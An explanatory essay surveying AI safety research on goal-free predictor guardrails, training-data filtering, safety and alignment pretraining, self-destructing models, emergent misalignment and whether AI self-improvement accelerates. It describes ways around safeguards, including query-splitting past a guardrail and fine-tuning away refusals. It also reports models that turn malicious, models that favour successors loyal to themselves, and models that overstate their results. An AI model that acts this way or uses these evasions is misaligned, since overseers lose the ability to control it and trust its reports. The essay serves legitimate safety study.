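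A question about the probability of A given B has no single right answer if the premise, B, is impossible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which in this case is 0/0, so any answer fits. If B is merely very unlikely, a small error can change the answer a lot. For example, if B has a probability of four in a million and A and B together have a probability of two in a million, the right answer is 50 per cent. An error of one in a million in the second figure changes it to 25 or 75 per cent. The guardrail is therefore meant to reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises.

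The design also assumes that factual statements will keep their intended meaning. The estimator might instead learn to treat "X is true" as "a careful person would say X", and then its answers would be imitation again. The 2026 paper expects the intended meaning to hold because the statements have to fit so many records at once, including measurements and contradictory claims. It concedes that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words. The design calls for training from scratch, but LawZero's short-term plan is to fine-tune existing language models as guardrails. Those models could bring along the human tendencies that contextualisation is supposed to keep out.

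Even if all this holds, the favourable sign applies only to harm from the predictor's own errors and hidden aims. A more accurate predictor is also more useful to someone planning an attack. The tendency to do harm then comes from the user, and better predictions increase the capacity to do it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose that depositors stay calm if the system puts a bank's chance of failure at 10 per cent or less, and the true chance is then 2 per cent. If the system announces a higher figure, they panic and the chance is 95 per cent. A forecast q is consistent only if

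q = chance of the event when the system announces q

Both 2 and 95 per cent pass this test, so if the system can give either forecast, its choice determines whether the bank is likely to fail. In other cases no forecast passes. For example, a forecast that puts the chance of a traffic jam above 50 per cent might keep enough drivers at home to cut that chance to 10 per cent, while any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent.

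The 2025 paper's remedy is a counterfactual question: how likely would the event be if nobody ever saw the answer? For the bank, this gives 2 per cent. The system no longer has a choice to make, but its answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. In the traffic example, its answer would be 90 per cent, and publishing that figure would lower the chance to 10 per cent.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a version that accounts for the forecast's effect. During training, developers only ask what the probability would be if the system announced a given forecast q, and they repeat this for different values of q. For the bank, the right answer is 2 per cent when q is 5 per cent and 95 per cent when q is 50 per cent. Each question has one right answer, so the estimator still has nothing to choose. They say that making sure these counterfactual answers are accurate "remains an open problem".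 One difficulty is that a system announces only one forecast on each occasion, so the records never show what effect a different forecast would have had. The 2026 paper suggests adding small artificial cases in which forecasts have known effects.

Something still has to pick the forecast to announce. The overview suggests choosing the one that commits to the least about the future. If that means the forecast nearest to 50 per cent, the system would announce 95 per cent and probably ruin the bank. In the 2026 paper, separate software chooses the safer forecast by explicit rules. This would save the bank, but people would have to write a preference about outcomes into the software, though others could then read and check that preference.

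### Experimental evidence

LawZero writes in its overview that it is evaluating each component at increasing scale, but gives no results. The 2025 paper cites experiments in which neural networks learned to generate causal explanations of data roughly in proportion to how probable each one was given the data. The experiments covered narrow subjects with short theories and used networks much smaller than today's leading models. Bengio's earlier bound on the probability of harm has been tested on a toy problem with ten options.

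The 2026 paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. It proposes tests that developers could run, such as checking whether the predictor gives a factual question the same probability after the question is paraphrased or translated. The small experiments make parts of the design plausible, but they do not test whether a large predictor would remain free of goals.

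### The case that imitation is safe enough

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a simpler predictor that learns only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person in both respects, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

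Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a goal-seeking subroutine that forms inside the imitator and takes it over. One is that predicting a person who is making plans requires an ability to plan, which the imitator might then use for itself. They reply that the imitator can work out a plan without carrying it out. If it computes which emails a person would send, the result is only numbers in the computer's memory.

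In another scenario, a hidden subroutine imitates people faithfully during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that the subroutine's only useful function during training would be to approve the human imitation every time. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually replace the subroutine or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

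An earlier theorem gives some support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator and asks for help less often as it learns. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit.

The argument is strongest for extinction and much weaker for ordinary harm, since people do lie, steal and sabotage. If a person would do something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, a perfect imitator that held a billion conversations would do so about 1,000 times. The 2025 Scientist AI paper, which Cohen co-wrote, warns that imitators could learn human deception and self-preservation and then surpass people through speed, tools and sheer numbers. We also can't know from history what people would do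 with total control, because nobody has had it. But an imitator would first have to gain that control, which would itself depart from human behaviour.

The argument also doesn't cover most of the AI that people use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base policy. Imitation may make the base policy safe, but the later training rewards success. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider advanced agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk.

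### When the user does not know what to ask

A predictor with no goals and no errors can still contribute to a disaster. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who posts as johnswentworth, gives an example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). A well-meaning user asks an AI to design a fusion power generator, and the AI supplies a working design. Someone could turn the generator into a bomb, but the user does not think to ask about that.

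Wentworth argues that powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for humans, which are also the problems where humans are least likely to know the risks. Restricting access to careful people is therefore necessary but not sufficient. He compares this to an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear right next to each other. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a little rubber wheel on its lever. A designer can solve such a problem once, whereas users have to avoid it every time. If users overlook a serious danger in one design out of 1,000, the chance that they overlook at least one in 1,000 designs is

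1 − 0.999^1000 = about 63 per cent

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, and that AI could help continue the decline. If the rate in this example halved after every hundred designs, users would overlook an average of only 0.2 dangers in total, however many designs they requested. That would be acceptable for table saws but not for a cheap nuclear weapon. Another commenter objected that the scenario is about dangerous technology spreading rather than an AI with the wrong aims. That is true, and it is why removing the AI's aims does not solve the problem.

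The Scientist AI's guardrail partly addresses this problem because it estimates the harm from releasing a design even if the user never asks about it. To catch this case, the guardrail would have to predict what strangers might do with the design years later, and its developers would have to count any resulting harm as harm from releasing the design. A guardrail that blocked every design with a possible harmful use would also block many of the designs that make the system valuable.

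### Turning a predictor into an agent

People can supply the goal that a predictor lacks. A short program can ask the predictor what someone would do to achieve an aim, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The program keeps memory between questions even though the predictor does not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that users could do this on purpose or by accident.

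LawZero's first reply is to restrict access. The public could ask only factual questions, and could not ask how agents behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that these two restrictions on questions may be enough for a safe public service.

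A program could still get around the ban on questions about agents. It could write 1,000 plans, ask the predictor for the probability that each would succeed, and carry out the one with the highest probability. Every question would be factual. The program would also tend to select plans whose chances the predictor overestimates, much as best-of-n sampling tends to select answers that a reward model overrates. To stop such a program, the filter would have to detect a dangerous project from separate questions that might each look harmless. Since the predictor has no memory, other software would have to keep track of the questions.

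LawZero also replies that a goal-free predictor could protect people from agents that companies will build anyway. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor serves as a guardrail. It estimates the chance that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. This is active safety, because the hazard is present again and a separate check has to catch it. According to the 2025 paper, the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Developers would therefore have to improve the predictor as quickly as the agents, and anyone running an agent could leave the guardrail out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures cannot solve this alone, and also call for laws and international treaties.

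## Removing dangerous knowledge and tying safety to capability

The Scientist AI would have no goals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is another form of hazard elimination, and researchers have tested it on real language models. Other designs leave the knowledge in and try to make a model's abilities depend on its safety, so that anyone who removes the safety loses the abilities.

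### Filtering biology out of the training data

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and change. Safeguards added in post-training rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model never trained on text about biological threats would be harder to adapt for harmful use. They used related but harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

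A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched all the training data for these terms. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged the meaning of the text, not just its vocabulary. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term search, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the data.

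The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard four-option test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

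O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Harmless training on encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

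Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since even the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information supplied at run time. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge, although a person could use the same tool directly. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

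Removing dangerous knowledge from a model protects against misuse only until someone supplies that knowledge, and a more capable model would probably make better use of it. A more capable model might also work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model, so nobody knows how quickly the protection weakens as capability grows.

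Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. They tested another group's models, which had been trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered text. Filtering lowers expected harm by reducing a model's capacity to do one kind of damage, but it does little about the model's tendency to do damage in general.

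### Teaching values along with skills

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose shaping a model's tendencies from the start of training. Developers now teach a model skills first and values afterwards, which Aydin and colleagues think makes the values easy to remove. They would instead rewrite the training data as the experiences of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow a remark that "I" am reading it today. An encyclopaedia article on forestry might become a kind grandfather's explanation, with lessons about stewardship. Simple material would come before complex, and values would be present from the first token. Because the model would learn every fact through the same "I", they expect its skills would be harder to turn against its values.

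They support this with reactor history. In their account, the first designers concentrated on getting energy from fission at all, and engineers then added devices to contain the weaknesses of those designs. They say Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail, which led to massive research on reactors that were safe by design. This chronology is doubtful, because Teller set out to build a reactor with protective feedback in 1956, and EBR-II shut itself down without a scram three weeks before Chernobyl.

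The physical comparison is stronger than the historical one. In ordinary reactor fuel, the uranium-238 that provides Doppler feedback is in the same pellets as the uranium-235 that provides most of the power, so an operator cannot remove the feedback without removing the fuel. Aydin and colleagues want a model's values and skills to be mixed as thoroughly. They offer no experiment showing that this is possible, and describe their proposal as food for thought. They also accept that developers would have to settle on a set of values before training began, and that the resulting model might adapt poorly to new roles.

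### Safety pretraining

Less radical versions of the idea do have experimental results. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. They scored web text for harmfulness, then had language models rewrite some harmful passages as careful explanations. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about why the request was wrong.

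All the models then received the same kind of safety training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models a little further on harmless school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
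| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | about 8% |

The warning marker is a special token that the researchers scattered through harmful passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure can drop the continuations that the marker is most likely to follow. Introducing the marker only in post-training left the success rate at about 30 per cent, so introducing it earlier mattered. The model performed about as well on standard ability tests as one trained on raw web text.

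Training on only the safest text made models less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering is better suited to removing knowledge than to shaping behaviour.

### Alignment pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from training text about AI. They started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered design and added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The researchers then gave the models thousands of two-option questions. One asked whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the current model's goals.

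The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Removing discussion of AI from the data helped less, lowering the rate from 45 to 31 per cent. The benefit of the added documents lasted through identical post-training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent. The added documents reduced the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

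The timing of the documents matters to the case for model raising. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, against 13.2 per cent when the documents were present throughout. The model could therefore take on values after it had learned nearly all its skills, which suggests that the two were not closely entangled. Documents about misbehaving AI also had a larger effect on the pretrained model when they were added late, so late training can make a model more or less aligned.

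The models were small and answered short questions, and a model's choice between two sentences may differ from what it would do as an agent with tools. Even at face value, the results show that pretraining can make good behaviour more durable, not that a model would lose its skills if it stopped behaving well.

### Models that break when someone trains them to do harm

Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2022. They looked for parameters that would let a model adapt easily to harmless tasks but poorly to harmful ones. In *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), Wang, Zhu and Wang argue that strong attacks still defeat this approach because nothing links the harmless tasks to the harmful ones. Their own method, SEAM, links the two.

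Training works with gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the error fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. SEAM calculates one gradient for harmful examples and another for ordinary ones, then adjusts the model so that the two point in opposing directions. A small step of harmful training then affects the model's ordinary work as follows:

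change in ordinary error ≈ −step size × length of harmful gradient × length of ordinary gradient × cosine of the angle between them

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the step size is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.5, one training step on the harmful task lowers the ordinary error by 0.005. If SEAM has brought the cosine to −0.5, the same step raises the ordinary error by 0.005, and the damage builds up over hundreds of steps. SEAM also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests and makes harmful examples harder to learn, so an attacker needs more steps.

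The main tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Before any attack, the protected model averaged 50.8 per cent on four ability tests, and the original averaged 51.6 per cent. Weak attacks left the protected model capable and mostly harmless. Under the strongest attack, its average fell below 30 per cent, close to the score from guessing on some tests, and its answers became useless.

The protection largely carried over to types of harm that SEAM had not covered. After the strongest such attack, the unprotected model scored 77.5 per cent for harmfulness and 48.9 for ability, while the protected model scored 0 and 26.6. However, the mildest attack hardly affected the protected model's ability and raised its harmfulness to 11.7 per cent, slightly over the 10 per cent at which Wang, Zhu and Wang count a capable model as compromised.

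SEAM resembles built-in feedback more than filtering or safety pretraining does. The response comes from the model's own parameters, and the more aggressively someone trains the model toward harm, the more ability it loses. But SEAM responds only to harmful training, not to rising capability or uncertainty. A cleverly worded request that misleads the model does not trigger it. Wang, Zhu and Wang have not tested it on very large models. They also leave open whether an attacker could train for one harmful task while protecting the model's general ability.

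### The AI-45° law

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory want safety and capability to rise together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) plots safety against capability, so that if both improve at the same rate, progress follows a 45-degree line. If capability gets far ahead of safety, progress falls far below the line into a "red line" region of catastrophic risk, and a "yellow line" gives early warning of this. Despite its name, the law is a guiding principle, not a measured regularity. Yang and colleagues think actual progress is well below the line. *R²AI* (2025), a later restatement, adds that staying above the line may slow innovation unnecessarily.

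The angle has no fixed meaning, because safety and capability have no common unit. If a laboratory scored its safety tests out of 200 instead of 100, the same progress would follow a line at about 63 degrees. Staying on the line would also not guarantee lower expected harm, because a model can misbehave less often and still do more damage each time.

The laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the principle. The developers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images. They trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with separate models that scored its answers for safety, values and knowledge. The model's average rose from 63.4 to 89.2 per cent on four safety tests and from 61.2 to 68.9 on five general tests. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 86.3 to 74.9, which the developers describe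 as "no significant drop". They also found that the automatic safety judge they used to score deliberate attacks sometimes gave harmful answers low harm scores.

SafeWork-R1 is good evidence that safety and general ability need not conflict. Both improved because the training rewarded both. Rewarding both does not make either depend on the other, and a later developer could reward ability alone.

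### When narrow bad training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented the flawed code as educational.

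Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it extends well beyond code. They trained models on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When one model trained on bad car advice was asked how to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, and in models that had never had safety training.

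The OpenAI researchers also found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to bad characters. Strengthening one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned the character in pretraining, and the narrow training brought it out.

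Emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour in one field is tied to bad behaviour in others, which gives some support to the hope of teaching good character broadly. But the misaligned models could still write coherent, relevant answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that one skill fell substantially after one kind of misaligning training, fell slightly after another and improved after training on bad medical advice. The models became worse at self-recognition in every case, and retraining self-recognition made them better behaved. Apart from this, misalignment did not consistently reduce ability, so a misaligned model may be as useful to an attacker as it was before.

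Better pretraining has not yet solved this. Tice and colleagues found that their added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### How easily the damage can be reversed

The OpenAI researchers found that about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Even examples unrelated to good behaviour could work. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such quick recoveries can be misleading. They trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples were enough to restore it, and it then stayed well behaved even when they tried to corrupt it again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could corrupt the restored model again.

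Other results are also mixed. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), retraining repaired only part of the damage and often made models slightly less useful, and some training methods left them less safe than before. Prevention may work better if it completely blocks the internal patterns behind misalignment instead of penalizing them. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), penalties failed in earlier studies because training bypassed them, but blocking the relevant directions altogether still worked after a second pass through the data.

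Safety was easiest to restore when training on harmless examples had weakened a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 safety examples reversed the effect of 5,000. In one test, adding a fixed piece of text at run time, without retraining, cut the success rate of harmful requests from 85.7 to about 35 per cent. The models' general abilities stayed broadly the same throughout.

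That ease of repair is useful to developers, but it makes it harder to hope that safety and capability can be made inseparable. If a model's skills depended on its values, losing the values would damage the skills. In these experiments, people could remove safety and restore it with little effect on the model's skills. SEAM shows that developers can create such a dependence on purpose, at least in small models and against one kind of tampering. They would have to build it into every model they release, because otherwise an attacker could switch to a model without it.

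## Whether AI self-improvement slows itself down

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement helps produce the next one. If this loop weakened by itself as AI improved, capability growth would have a natural brake, whatever safeguards any particular model had.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction and asked how much more an AI would improve by putting its existing ability back into research. He and Nate Soares also discussed nuclear reactors in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

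### What decides whether progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with a fixed set of computers running one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If those two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they need 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only when the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

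The general rule, with A for the quality of the software, is

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m − b)

where m is the return to research effort and b is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the research effort pushes progress 2^m times as hard, but progress is 2^b times as difficult. The exponent m − b works like a feedback coefficient, because its sign determines whether better software raises or lowers the growth rate. Researchers usually report the ratio r = m/b, and growth accelerates when r is above 1.

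Take b = 1. With m = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as long as the last. With m = 1.2, each takes 2^(−0.2) = 0.87 times as long, and the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is

1 / (1 − 0.87) = about 7.7 times the length of the first

Mathematically, A becomes infinite at that point, but in practice r would fall as the software approached the limits of what the hardware could do. Eth and Davidson think those limits may be far off. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers trained the largest models of early 2025 with close to 10^26.

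A reactor with constant positive reactivity has a constant doubling time, which corresponds to r = 1. An r above 1 resembles the EBR-I accident, in which power rose faster and faster as the fuel warmed. An r below 1 acts as a brake, but a weaker one than Doppler feedback. A reactor with negative feedback settles at a new power level, whereas the software keeps improving without limit, though more and more slowly.

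Software whose improvement is slowing down can still improve quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. They assume m = 1, which makes b about 1.43, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress when they wrote, including progress from hardware.

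### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from one study by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field. The last column below uses Eth and Davidson's assumption that m = 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
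|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |

The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate because these figures leave out new abilities that do not show up as efficiency and some improvements made after training. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that their own estimate and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same Epoch study, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

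Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that these models treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion has two requirements. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, because otherwise a fixed supply of computing power is spread over more and more tasks. It also has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, or the tasks that only humans can do will slow the research down.

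On recent data, the requirement for taking over new tasks looks easier to meet, with a return of 3.45 where anything above 1 is enough. The return on efficiency is much closer to the line. Efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and research staff at about 0.86 (a factor of 2.4), which gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49 per cent of the simulations. This is not a 49 per cent probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli points out, because the data are too noisy and too historical to support one. The four estimates behind the efficiency figure run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Used alone, the lowest would put the return at 0.1 and the highest at 1.36, so nobody can yet tell whether this brake has the right sign.

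### Whether research runs short of computing power

AI research needs people or programs to devise experiments and computers to run them. If automated researchers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the researchers might have to wait for their experiments to finish. In the simple model, m would then fall towards zero, and with b = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

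How serious this is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing between 2014 and 2024.

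The two versions of the estimate lead to opposite conclusions. The first counts raw computing power and yields an elasticity of 2.58. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. The second counts experiments at close to the size of the companies' largest models and yields an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

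The choice between the versions therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

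Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, more efficient software also makes the largest models effectively bigger, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run does not change. In that version, being able to work at a thousandth of the size gives a company a thousand times as many experiments, but only once, so researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to remove the bottleneck.

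One of the studies behind Tadepalli's efficiency figure also suggests that computing power matters a great deal. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such gains might be hard to repeat if the scale stopped growing. However, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capability in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

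Training time may also slow self-improvement, because a new model can take months to train. Like delayed neutrons in a reactor, it slows the feedback loop without reversing it, and more efficient software could shorten training.

None of these brakes would be hard to override. The estimates of r assume a fixed supply of chips, but companies that sell better AI can use the revenue to buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second loop, from capability to revenue to computing power, can accelerate progress even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

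### How much of the research AI does now

An estimate of r applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research. To measure the loop's strength today, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also took r to be about 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. AI can supply that extra research only if each point on the index makes research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1.15^4.5 is nearly 2.

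Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on how much AI speeds up engineers. At that level, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, and the loop does not sustain itself. However, the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To produce the estimate, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its models rate how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings task by task.

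AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. If every task is essential, and Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share were 90 per cent, the limit would be 10 times, and at 99 per cent it would be 100 times. The need for human work therefore slows research a lot now, but this effect weakens as AI becomes more capable, whereas a safety feedback should get stronger.

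Coming up with original ideas may be among the last parts of AI research to be automated. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

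Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from the Princeton evaluation project CRUX. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

AI is much further along with work that follows a known method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna, another OpenAI model, from a rather vague prompt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company does not yet have a system that can design its own successor without help, but that one could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

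People inside and outside the companies also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. After its employees reported becoming about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up their labour about fivefold would be enough. The estimates differ largely because Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much everything other than labour holds research back.

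### Whether an AI would decline to build its successor

The brakes discussed so far come from the difficulty of research. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) suggests that one could also come from the AI's own goals. An AI considering whether to build a far more capable system would have the same reason to fear it as people do, since the new system's goals might differ from the AI's own.

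Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve the problem. In Salib's example, the objective rewards making paper clips, and the first AI has learned to value bending metal into clips. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. By the first AI's standards, the successor would waste metal and compete for resources. The first AI would therefore do better not to build a successor until it could align one with its own goals.

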